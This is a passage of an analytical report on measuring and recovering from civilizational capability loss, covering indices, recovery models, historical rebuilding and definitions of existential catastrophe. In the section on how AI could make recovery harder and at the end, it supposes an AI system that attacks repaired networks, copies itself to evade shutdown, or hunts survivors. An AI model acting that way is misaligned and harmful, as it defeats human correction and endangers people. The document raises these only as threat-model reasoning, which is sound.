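| 1990 | 1.00 | 69 | 993,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1994 | 0.65 | 64 | 525,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2000 | 0.67 | 65 | 426,000 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 2010 | 1.08 | 69 | 369,000 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 2020 | 1.22 | 71–72 | 346,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

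By all three rules, there was a sustained loss, if that means a level at least 25% below the baseline for at least ten years. By the arithmetic mean, it lasted from about 1994 to the mid-2000s. By the geometric mean and the minimum, it was still going on in 2020, when output was well above its 1990 level and people were living longer. The number of researchers accounts for the entire difference between these results.

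That number probably overstates the loss of scientific capacity. Some Soviet institutes employed more people than they had useful work for, and the researchers who stayed gained computers and better access to foreign science. Many of those who left moved into business or went abroad, so the world kept at least some of their skills. Still, a fall of nearly two-thirds over 30 years is too large to dismiss. A list of the techniques that Russian laboratories could still perform would be better evidence than the number of researchers.

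The other two columns need similar care. Official output fell by about 43% between 1990 and 1998, while electricity generation fell by only about a quarter. The difference may partly reflect unrecorded business, and some of the lost output was goods that few people wanted. Life expectancy had risen in the late 1980s during a campaign against alcohol, so 1990 is a rather high baseline. A five-year drop in life expectancy is a disaster for a country at peace, but it lowers the score by only about 7%, because life expectancy never comes close to zero.

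Any duration rule risks confirming a decline too late for anyone to respond. Output fell by about 5% in 1991 and about another 14% in 1992, so an alarm would have come almost at once. But a ten-year rule couldn't have confirmed a sustained loss until around 2004, when the economy was already growing quickly. Anyone who wanted to save a research institute in 1994 would have had to act on the alarm, before the loss was confirmed.

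### Late and missing data

Official figures arrive late even in normal times. UNDP published its HDI figures for 2021 in September 2022, and those for 2023 in May 2025. The committee of economists that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, argues that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI develops quickly. It recommends tracking many imperfect indicators in real time rather than relying on one definitive measure. This seems right for capability loss as well, although quick figures are often less accurate, and officials may have to revise them.

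A catastrophe could also disrupt the collection of statistics. Suppose a world index covers ten regions. Seven are at 0.9 of their baseline, while three have fallen to 0.2 and stopped reporting. The reported average is 0.9, but the true average is 0.69. Similar gaps in data have occurred on a smaller scale. UNDP left Somalia out of its HDI rankings for many years after the state collapsed because it lacked data. During the pandemic, many of the countries with the weakest institutions recorded only a small share of their COVID-19 deaths.

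Analysts then have to decide what a gap in the evidence means, and they can get it badly wrong. In 2019, members of the Seshat team published a study in *Nature* on whether large societies developed before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. They retracted it in 2021 after critics showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence of their absence. The study's data and methods were public, which helped the critics find the problem. In *A bad time for (some) theories but a good time for history?*, the team had cited this openness to outside checks as part of its defense of the study.

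The safest approach for a capability index is to publish the share of places that reported alongside the average, and to treat a sudden stop in reporting as a possible warning sign. Satellite images of city lights could then show whether a region that had stopped reporting still had electricity. Statistical offices could also keep paper records and practise collecting basic figures by hand, since an office that compiled everything with AI might lose its statistics in the same failure it needed to measure.

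### Alarms and automatic responses

Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators of AI progress as trip wires, meaning alarms that automatically trigger a response when a threshold is crossed. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers had expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people argue about their significance once AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They think the indicators are more useful for guiding regular assessment.

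One of their examples illustrates the first difficulty. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. On Anthropic's index for August 2026, AI did at least large parts of the work in more than 90% of the company's AI research but led only 26% of it. Whether Anthropic had passed 50% therefore depends on what "substantially" means.

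An indicator can also become less reliable once something important depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a power company must have at least 100 operators who have restarted a dead grid in a drill to keep its licence, it may make the drills easier.

These arguments concern AI progress and apply only partly to capability loss. A threshold set in advance is useful during a slow decline, when each year's fall seems too small to justify action and officials can always find a reason to wait. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed such a threshold for US recessions in 2019. Under her rule, the government would automatically send money to households once the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Unemployment reached the threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Automatic payments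 would have been a mistake that time, though perhaps a tolerable one if they usually arrived when people needed them.

An automatic response is easiest to justify when it is cheap and easy to reverse. For example, a law could require an independent withdrawal test within three months whenever the number of operators who have restarted a dead grid falls by a quarter. If the alarm were false, the country would have paid for one unnecessary drill. Shutting down every AI system on the grid would be a poor automatic response, because if the alarm were right, the remaining operators might not be able to run the grid without AI.

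## Whether lost capability can be recovered

A loss can meet every criterion for a sustained decline and still be reversible. Survivors of a disaster might leave laboratories in ruins for 200 years because they have more urgent things to do, then restore them within a few decades. A loss is permanent only if no realistic way to regain the capability remains.

### Why a missed deadline proves little

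A simple model shows why a missed recovery date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Suppose a country normally has 80% of its industrial equipment in working order, and 16% of the working equipment breaks down each year. Repairs need working factories to make parts and working transport to deliver them, so the repair rate depends on the square of the share that works:

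$$x_{t+1} = x_t + x_t^2\,(1-x_t) - 0.16\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the share of a country's equipment in working order and $1-x_t$ is the share waiting for repair. Repairs and breakdowns balance at 80% and at 20%. If the working share falls to just above 20%, it slowly climbs back to 80%, but below 20% equipment breaks down faster than anyone can repair it.

| Share working after the disaster | Outside help | After 10 years | After 20 years |
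|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 40% | 78% |
| 15% | None | 9% | 3% |
| 15% | Neighbours repair 2% of the broken equipment each year | 34% | 78% |

After five years, the country that started at 25% has reached only 30%, so a five-year deadline would count it as a failure along with the country that never recovers. Distinguishing them would require comparing repairs with breakdowns. Even the 3% in the table doesn't prove that all industry is permanently lost, since people could strip broken machines for parts or go back to simpler ones.

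Before a disaster, the most anyone can do is estimate the chance that a loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki write $F$ for a hazardous process, such as a cyberattack or growing reliance on AI, and $E_{\text{civ}}$ for the permanent loss of sufficient civilizational capacity. The chance of avoiding that loss is

$$Q_{\text{civ}} = P(E_{\text{civ}}^c \mid F)$$

where the superscript $c$ means that the event doesn't happen. This is not quite the chance of recovering from a collapse. Suppose that 100 equally likely attacks would cause 20 collapses, and that 5 of those would be permanent. $Q_{\text{civ}}$ is then 95%, while the chance of recovery once a collapse has happened is 75%. Two experts could quote these numbers at each other and agree completely.

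For a civilization-scale catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki define a broader probability, $Q_{\text{cat}}$, of avoiding extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment altogether. The chance of a catastrophe that goes with one of these outcomes is

$$p_{\text{cat}}\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}})$$

where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the chance of the catastrophe. They give no numbers, and they note that disempowerment could also come about gradually, without any catastrophe, so the formula leaves out part of the risk.

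They also warn against judging a safety measure by $Q_{\text{cat}}$ alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and humanity avoids a permanent loss in 45 of them, so $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is 90%. A new safeguard prevents 40 of those 45 recoverable catastrophes and one of the five permanent ones. Nine catastrophes remain, five of them recoverable, so $Q_{\text{cat}}$ falls to 56%. Yet the safeguard has helped, because permanent losses fall from five to four and total catastrophes from 50 to nine.

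### People and buildings after the Second World War

Estimating these probabilities requires evidence about what people manage to rebuild, and one of the most useful comparisons comes from German and Austrian science. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from 1933 onwards, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two shocks to compare the loss of people with the loss of physical capital. A 10% loss of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing other scientists. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations in the short run, but the reduction did not last.

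The fourfold difference is hard to interpret, because a tenth of the scientists may be worth more than a tenth of the buildings. The difference in persistence is more informative. A university that loses its laboratory can hire builders to replace it, but one that loses its best physicists also loses the people most able to choose and train their successors. Physics Today's *German Science* (1951) reported that the outstanding scientists whom Germany lost were "never successfully replaced", though that was only six years after the war. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, so the loss to German science was larger than the loss to the world.

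The physical side can recover quickly, as it did in Japanese cities after the American bombing of 1944 and 1945. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* covers 303 cities, 66 of which were targeted. Half of the targeted cities lost more than 50.9% of their built-up area. The paper compares each city's growth from 1947 to 1960 with its growth during the war, using deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of the bombs. A coefficient of 0 would mean that bombed cities regained none of the relative size they had lost, and −1 would mean that they regained all of it. The estimate was −1.05. Adjusted for each city's prewar growth rate, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so a full recovery took between 15 and 20 years.

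Government reconstruction money seems to have made little difference. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Davis and Weinstein think the cities recovered because the bombs didn't remove the advantages of their locations, such as a good harbour or a wide plain.

This finding is about cities' shares of the population, so the study would have found no damage to recover from if every city in Japan had lost half its people. About 80% of the cities were virtually untouched. In those with casualties, an average of 1% of residents died, and most of the remaining population loss came from people who left because their homes had burned down. They could return with their skills. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder tests because the bombs immediately killed about 21% and 8.5% of their residents,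 respectively. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends.

Hiroshima's recovery may not have been inevitable. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, found that the pattern of activity within the city recovered within five years. Their model explains this by the benefits that people and businesses get from being near one another. But the same model has another stable outcome in which the centre never recovers, because reopening a shop in a ruined centre is worthwhile only if others are returning too. A recovery can therefore fail because people doubt that others will return, even when the people, land and knowledge are all still there.

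City-wide averages can also hide lasting losses. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of research on the Tokyo firebombing, describes modest inequalities between neighbourhoods that persisted for decades while the city as a whole boomed.

### Sixteen centuries after Rome

Recovery from the fall of the western Roman Empire took much longer, at least by the best-known numerical index. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done, which is close to what this report calls civilizational capability. He scores the most developed part of "the West" and "the East" from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE on four components:

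- **Energy capture** is the energy people obtain per person, including food and fuel.
- **Organization** is measured by the size of the largest city.
- **War-making capacity** covers armies and their weapons.
- **Information technology** covers the means of storing and sharing information, and how widely people use them.

The Western score peaked in the first century CE and returned to that level only around 1700, roughly 1,600 years later.

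The date depends heavily on how Morris combines the components. Rome had about a million people at its height, and no later European city was as large until London around 1800. By then Europeans had been printing books for more than 300 years, and their armies had cannon that no Roman legion could have withstood. City size therefore recovered long after 1700, while book production and military power had far surpassed the Roman level centuries earlier.

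The society that regained the score was also different from the one that lost it, because Morris scores whichever region is leading at the time. The Western core included Italy from about 250 BCE to 250 CE, then lay between modern Iraq, Egypt and Greece, and moved north and west after 1400 until it took in Britain and the Netherlands. Critics object that this leaves out most of the people alive at any time. The index can also miss a place's permanent loss of a capability if another place in the same half of Eurasia does well.

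Morris sets out several other objections himself, including that he has chosen the wrong components or made factual errors. Nobody measured Roman energy use, so historians infer economic activity from evidence such as shipwrecks and lead pollution. If the Roman figures are too high, the recovery came earlier than 1700. Morris checks this by plotting energy capture with lower Roman and higher early modern estimates. He also shifts all the scores by 10% and 20% to see whether the comparison between East and West still holds. The components also overlap, because a large city needs a large supply of energy. Because weapons count as development, a civilization could lose points by disarming.

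The 1,600-year figure overstates the gap for humanity as a whole. Morris found that an East Asian region was more advanced than the West from about 550 to 1750 CE, according to Princeton University Press, which published his later book on the index. An index that tracked whichever region was leading would therefore show a shallower fall after Rome, and probably a shorter one.

### Help from places that had not collapsed

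All these recoveries had outside help. After 1945, Japan could import oil, food and machinery, and West Germany received American aid. Medieval Europe got paper and gunpowder from China by way of the Islamic world. Greece lost writing after about 1200 BCE and recovered it some 400 years later by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who had not lost writing.

Isolation seems to slow science even without destruction. After the First World War, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues and kept them out of conferences, and the two sides stopped ordering each other's journals. Waldinger says in an interview with his university, LMU (*Science is always best when international collaboration is involved*), that scientific advances slow down when people don't share ideas globally. According to Physics Today, Germany's isolation during the Second World War also worked against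 a quick scientific recovery afterward.

In the repair model above, these historical cases resemble the country whose neighbours fix 2% of its broken equipment each year, which is enough to turn a permanent loss into a 20-year recovery. After a global loss there would be no neighbours to help, so a disaster of the same depth could be permanent. The historical recoveries show that people rebuild quickly when they can buy or borrow what they lack, but they are very weak evidence of how people would rebuild if nobody had it.

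### Could survivors rebuild industry?

The philosopher Toby Ord counts unrecoverable collapse among the three main types of existential catastrophe, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. But he argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity would probably recover from a collapse. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, reach similar conclusions. Their evidence is indirect because there has never been a global industrial collapse.

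**People have built civilizations from nothing several times.** Farming began independently in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and other places, and cities and states followed in many of them. This is good evidence that survivors who had lost everything would eventually farm and build cities again. It is weaker evidence that they would industrialize, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once and later countries copied it. Farming also appeared only in about the last 12,000 years, after the last ice age, although *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. A stable climate may have been essential. If a catastrophe made the climate much less stable, these cases would be a poor guide to recovery.

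**Survivors would start with far more than their ancestors had.** They would have domesticated crops and animals, libraries, and the knowledge that engines and vaccines are possible. Ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined metal. Ord points out that it is easier to reforge iron from old railings than to smelt it from ore, and melting down scrap aluminium takes about 5% of the energy needed to make it new. But survivors would still need a source of energy, and books leave out the skills that people pass on by practice. The failed batches of Fogbank show how much trouble one missing detail can cause, even with surviving records and a large budget. Unlike the Fogbank engineers, though, survivors wouldn't have to reproduce an exact material, since any working antibiotic or water pump would do.

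Fuel is probably the most serious obstacle. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to extract. Ord argues that survivors could take coal from abandoned mines, because modern mining has opened up deposits that 18th-century miners couldn't have reached. MacAskill thinks enough accessible coal remains for now, but he warns that we are using up a reserve that survivors might one day need. Survivors could also use hydropower, or make steel with charcoal, as some Brazilian companies still do. Making charcoal requires a lot of forest, so an industrial revolution based on it would probably be slower and smaller. No one knows whether it could get as far as solar panels and nuclear reactors.

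Further disasters could also interrupt the rebuilding. Suppose recovery takes 300 years without a serious setback, and setbacks that send people back to the start arrive at random, once every 200 years on average. If $L$ is the time needed and $\lambda$ is the rate of setbacks, the expected wait for an uninterrupted stretch is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda L} - 1}{\lambda}$$

which comes to about 700 years. With a setback every 100 years, it is about 1,900 years. Repeated shocks can therefore delay recovery enormously without making it impossible. They make it impossible only if each attempt uses up something that doesn't grow back, such as accessible coal, or if one of the shocks kills everybody.

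A permanent return to pre-industrial life seems unlikely after most disasters that leave many survivors spread around the world. Rebuilding within a few generations is much less certain, and most of the people harmed would be alive during that period.

### How AI could make recovery harder

The arguments about farming and scrap metal assume that the disaster ends, as the bombing of Japan did. Davis and Weinstein note that the most powerful raids fell within the last five months of the war. After the war, people could rebuild without expecting the bombers to return. An AI system that had caused a disaster might keep attacking the repaired networks, or copy itself to new computers whenever someone switched it off.

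No country has had to restore its essential services while an AI system worked against the repairs, so any claim about whether one could must rest on argument. Even simple software can be hard to get rid of. Security researchers were still finding the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, on hundreds of thousands of computers more than ten years later. But it survived mainly because people didn't update old machines, and they would try much harder to remove software that was keeping the power off. An AI system would also need electricity and working computers, so a deep enough collapse might stop the system that caused it.

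Switching off the responsible system may not restore the lost capability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that other people and machines may already have acted on its outputs, and that a failure can delay its own repair. If communications fail, for example, repair crews can't coordinate to fix them. A society might then still have engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them to the same place.

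A slow loss through reliance creates a different problem, because the people affected may not want to reverse it. Suppose the AI that runs a hospital's scheduling and diagnosis fails for a week. Retraining the staff to manage without it would take months, so the hospital will sensibly restore the AI, which is the quickest way to help patients. Output will return to normal, but the staff's ability to work without AI won't have recovered. The same choice will come up after every outage, so a country could restore normal output dozens of times while becoming steadily less able to cope when AI fails.

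Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to switch off an AI system but no acceptable way to carry on without it. If the system's owners gain from the arrangement, they may also resist attempts to build an alternative. Recovery from a flood does not face this kind of resistance. Recovery from disempowerment may therefore depend less on rebuilding than on whether people can still overcome political opposition.

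Knowledge that people store in AI systems may also be harder to recover than knowledge in books. Reading a book takes no special equipment, but running a large AI model takes electricity and advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. If 10% of the surviving chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 35% would be left after ten years and 12% after 20. Models small enough for a laptop would be easier to keep running, and most of what AI systems know also exists in print. The risk of loss is greatest for knowledge that isn't recorded anywhere else, such as the design of a factory that an AI system runs and continually adjusts. It is unclear how much knowledge of this kind exists.

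The most predictable obstacle is a missing generation. In a hypothetical profession, 1,000 engineers with 40-year careers, evenly spread by age, stop training recruits because AI does the work. When training later resumes, each engineer, including the newly qualified, can teach one apprentice every five years, and nobody retires before finishing with an apprentice.

| Years without training | Engineers left | Further years needed to get back to 1,000 |
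|---|---|---|
| 10 | 750 | 5 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 |
| 30 | 250 | 15 |
| 40 | 0 | No one is left to teach |

For the first 30 years, each extra decade of delay adds only five years to the recovery. After another decade, no teachers are left. Anyone tracking the recovery time would see it lengthen slowly and steadily before a sudden loss. The numbers are invented, and a determined beginner can learn a good deal from books. But Waldinger's results suggest that losing the best people does lasting damage even when many of their colleagues remain.

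### How AI could speed up rebuilding

AI that survived a disaster might remove some of these obstacles. A model on a laptop with a solar panel could explain how to purify water, translate a German pump manual or help a nurse identify an infection. It could also tutor apprentices when human teachers were scarce. This help could be a very large advantage over survivors of earlier collapses, who had nothing comparable.

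Evidence that AI already helps people program, write or analyse data only partly supports the idea that it could help recover lost capability. Those people have working tools, reliable power and colleagues who can spot mistakes. Someone rebuilding a chemical plant from scrap would need advice on damaged equipment that no manual covers, and a wrong answer stated confidently could kill people. AI also can't supply what the records leave out, such as the impurity that mattered in Fogbank. It might have helped the engineers find the answer sooner by suggesting which steps to vary, but they would still have had to run the tests.

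A country that rebuilds with AI also risks rebuilding its dependence on AI. If it restores its power grid by following an AI system's instructions, electricity may return years earlier. But the programmers who did worst in the experiment by Shen and Tamkin were generally those who left most of the work to the AI, and people rushing to rebuild would have strong reasons to do the same. It would be sensible to restore essential services with whatever help is available, and then have the crews repeat some of the work without AI.

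### Testing recoverability in advance

Nobody can test the recovery of a civilization, but organisations can test parts of it before anything goes wrong.

| Measure | How to take it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restart by hand | Staff restore a service without AI or its usual software, without advance notice | The best crew happens to be on duty, or phones and roads work normally |
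| Spare stock | Compare spares with the number that one event could destroy | The spares sit next to the equipment they are meant to replace |
| Retraining time | Train beginners until they can do the job without AI | The trial uses expert teachers who may be gone when they're needed |
| Remaining teachers | Count the people who have done the task and could teach it, by age | Some haven't done it for 20 years |
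| Circular dependence | List what each service needs before it can restart | Suppliers may not know what their own suppliers need |

Drills are the most direct of these tests, and real attacks suggest that the skill they practise matters. In December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within hours, although some control systems took months to repair. The attack involved no modern AI, and the equipment was mostly undamaged. Still, it shows that people who can work without their computers can shorten an outage. A company whose substations had no manual switches, or whose crews had never used them, would have taken much longer to restore power.

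A restart time matters mainly in comparison with how long people can wait. If a city's water tanks last three days and the staff need five days to restart the pumps by hand, the city has no water for two days. It could prevent this with bigger tanks or more practice, and could find out which costs less. Restart time can also be compared with waiting time for hospital generators, food warehouses and payment systems.

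Circular dependence can prevent recovery. Power companies need telephones to coordinate a restart, and telephone networks need power. Either can start first if it has batteries or generators, but once both have run out of backup power, neither can. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are meant to replace. A backup AI system in the same data centre as the original would be one example, and a repair manual that exists only online is a more common one.

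Stored material helps only if someone can still use it. The Syrian civil war cut an agricultural research centre off from its seed bank in Aleppo, so in 2015 it withdrew duplicate seeds from the Svalbard vault in Norway. Its staff grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh copies back to the vault. This worked because the centre had stored duplicates abroad, still had people who knew how to grow them, and could rely on countries the war hadn't reached.

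Spare parts and drills cost money every year and may never be needed, so companies have a reason to cut them. Jackson argues that they can also be a competitive advantage. If damaging AI incidents become common, a country that adopts AI later but recovers from each incident faster could end up ahead of one that adopted it first. This is plausible for frequent, moderate incidents, though Jackson supports it with hypothetical scenarios rather than data. Companies would have much less incentive to prepare for a disaster that might happen once in a century, because that risk would not show up in their annual results. Governments would probably have to fund or require that preparation.

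Sienicki and Sienicki add that applying the results of drills and local incidents to a global disaster requires further assumptions, especially about which resources would survive and which backups would fail together. A grid company that restarts one region in six hours has used voltage, crews and telephone lines from neighbouring regions, whether or not the organisers intended it. A more demanding drill would forbid that help and record how much longer the restart took.

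## How capability loss differs from extinction

Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, which leaves nobody to measure or reverse it. Unlike extinction, capability loss comes in degrees, and people can measure it while it is happening and may be able to undo it. A loss that humanity never recovered from could still matter almost as much as extinction in the long run, because it could take away most of what the future might have held.

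### What people could observe

Capability loss comes in degrees, while extinction either happens or doesn't. A country that has lost half its grid engineers is better off than one that has lost 90% of them, and both can count the engineers who remain. A catastrophe that leaves 1,000 people alive is not extinction, even though it is almost as deadly as one that leaves none.

Forecasts of capability loss are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, at least for the size of the loss. Anyone who checks a forecast of extinction is alive, so they will always find that it hasn't happened. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance and one who gave a 0.01% chance would therefore have identical records. Bostrom made a similar point in *Existential risks* (2002), that betting on human extinction is foolish because even the winner would never get paid. After an unrecoverable collapse, survivors could measure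 how much capability they had lost, though they could never watch for long enough to confirm that the loss was permanent.

Even extinction has borderline cases. If the last few hundred people could no longer have children, humanity would still exist, though probably not for long. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that there is no clear agreement on what "humanity" means, and that the definition often affects whether and how we ought to prevent its extinction. For example, if people gradually evolved into a new species over a million years, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but nobody would have died early and few would call it a catastrophe.

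### Existential catastrophes that people survive

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by severity (endurable or terminal). For one person, a terminal outcome could be death, but also permanent severe brain injury or a life sentence in prison. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal, so humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe and still be alive.

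In 2013, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes:

- **Human extinction**, if it comes prematurely.
- **Permanent stagnation:** people survive but never reach technological maturity, roughly the highest level of technology that is possible.
- **Flawed realization:** they reach it, but in a way that is dismal and can't be put right.
- **Subsequent ruination:** they reach it with good prospects and later ruin them.

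Unrecoverable collapse is one kind of permanent stagnation. Another is a plateau, in which technology stops improving but does not decline. An existential catastrophe could therefore happen without any capability loss.

Ord's simpler classification in *The Precipice* consists of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He divides dystopias into those that people want, those that a few impose on everyone else, and those that nobody wants but that competition makes hard to escape. The last kind is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

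Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse. It occurs only if people lose both their influence over civilization's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. They acknowledge that deciding whether this has happened involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. For example, if elected governments always followed an AI system's advice, some people might consider that disempowerment, while others might think the governments were just taking good advice.

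| Outcome | Do people survive? | Can output stay high? | Can people regain what they lost? | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable capability loss | Yes | Sometimes, if AI does the work | Yes | No |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it drastically curtails humanity's potential |
| Extinction | No | Only if machines carry on | No | Yes, if premature |

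These outcomes can overlap. The survivors of a permanent collapse might also live under a regime they could never remove.

People use the term "existential risk" differently, which causes confusion. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) note in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that common definitions include catastrophes similar in magnitude to extinction, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. Willis and colleagues use the term only for extinction, as does the US law they were responding to. According to Coefficient Giving, which funds work on such risks, some people who work on them professionally reserve the term for events that would directly cause extinction or have other obvious long-term consequences. A claim that AI poses a "1% existential risk" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it includes permanent collapse and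 disempowerment.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's criteria are too narrow and that the field largely ignores the extensive research on genocide. Bostrom does mention genocide as a local terminal outcome. But destroying a people's language, institutions and skills is an unrecoverable collapse for them, and such cases could provide evidence about how societies permanently lose capabilities.

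### When a collapse becomes existential

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) examines how to define the term. Defining it as extinction would leave out a nuclear war after which advanced technology never returns, a permanent totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support.

Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves asks what "potential" means. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is nearly as good as before, yet most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe. The same applies to a collapse that leaves a 1% chance of recovery. Greaves concludes that it is better to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures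 weighted by how likely each one is. An event $C$ is then existential if

$$E[V] - E[V_C] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E[V_X])$$

where $V$ is the value of the future, $V_C$ is its value if $C$ happens, and $V_X$ is its value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The fraction $\alpha$ sets how much of the value has to go. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 units today and would have the same value after a full recovery from a collapse. It would be worth 5 if people survived but never recovered, and 0 if they went extinct.

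| Chance of recovery after the collapse | Expected value | Share lost | Existential at 50%? | Existential at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 76 | 24% | No | No |
| 40% | 43 | 57% | Yes | No |
| 2% | 7 | 93% | Yes | Yes |

On this approach, the collapse with a 40% chance of recovery could count as existential even if people later recovered. Greaves suggests calling this an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value. Sienicki and Sienicki would instead say that the recovery shows the collapse was never an existential outcome. Greaves also considers it reasonable to define existential catastrophe by how things actually turn out, though nobody could then be sure at the time whether a catastrophe was existential.

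Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. This excludes a hypothetical case where a sadist creates an enormous number of tortured people in one century and everything then returns to normal. But the requirement is hard to reconcile with calling a collapse existential when people eventually recover from it.

Greaves also separates causing a loss from revealing one. In her example, the public discovers that a dictatorship secretly made itself permanent years earlier. The discovery makes the future look much worse without making it worse. Greaves therefore calculates $V_C$ from what the event would change, excluding what it would reveal. The same distinction applies to skills. If an audit finds that nobody alive can make a certain vaccine, the loss happened when the last expert died or forgot how.

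Any yes-or-no label may lead people to ignore whatever falls below its threshold. The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that such terms encourage people to use rules of thumb instead of calculating expected value. In the table, the collapse with a 75% chance of recovery isn't existential by either threshold, but it destroys nearly a quarter of the future's expected value.

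### Adding up the probabilities

To get the total risk, Sienicki and Sienicki add a second term to their formula for the risk from a catastrophe:

$$p_{\text{existential}} = p_{\text{cat}}\,(1-Q_{\text{cat}}) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

The symbol $C$ now stands for the catastrophe, and the second term is the chance of reaching at least one of the three permanent endpoints ($E$) without it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and, if it happens, a 10% chance that it leads to a permanent endpoint. Catastrophe then contributes 10% × 10%, or 1%, to the total risk of a permanent endpoint. Suppose also that 2% of the futures without a catastrophe end in gradual, permanent disempowerment. That adds 90% × 2%, or 1.8%, for a total of 2.8%. An estimate that counted only catastrophes would miss nearly two-thirds of this risk.

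The choice also affects which precautions look worthwhile. If better cybersecurity halved the chance of a catastrophe and changed nothing else, the first term would fall to 0.5%. The second would rise slightly, to 1.9%, because more futures would avoid a catastrophe. The total would fall only from 2.8% to 2.4%.

Slow harm belongs in the first term when it leads to a catastrophe. One example is the "accumulative" route described by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI-related harms gradually weaken society until a critical event causes irreversible collapse, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this route less likely than a sudden one.

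The endpoints can't be added together because they can overlap. Suppose that, of 1,000 futures, 10 involve a catastrophe that leads to a permanent endpoint, and another 18 end in gradual disempowerment. The 10 include 2 extinctions, 5 unrecoverable collapses and 4 permanent disempowerments, which add up to 11 because one future includes both a collapse and disempowerment. An estimate of AI extinction risk would include only 2 of the 10 and none of the 18.

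### From collapse to extinction

Whether a collapse would kill everyone is a separate question. Luisa Rodriguez examined it in a 2020 EA Forum post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She assumed the initial catastrophe had happened and asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her verdict on extinction |
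|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | About 800 million | Infrastructure and climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | About 800,000 | Infrastructure and climate | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Luisa Rodriguez expects food and water supplies to fail and many more people to die, but stored goods would keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, long enough to learn to farm, hunt or fish. In the other cases, she bases her reasoning on how widely people are spread. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, summarise her view that catastrophes often leave some regions largely unaffected, and that as few as 300 survivors might restore the population.

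Dispersal makes extinction much less likely if the groups' fates are independent. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 80 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 80 die out is 0.9 to the power of 80, or about 0.02%. But if there is also a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a new pathogen, the chance of extinction rises to about 5%. An AI system that kept hunting for survivors would be a shared danger of this kind, so evidence from earthquakes and plagues is little help in estimating the risk it would pose.

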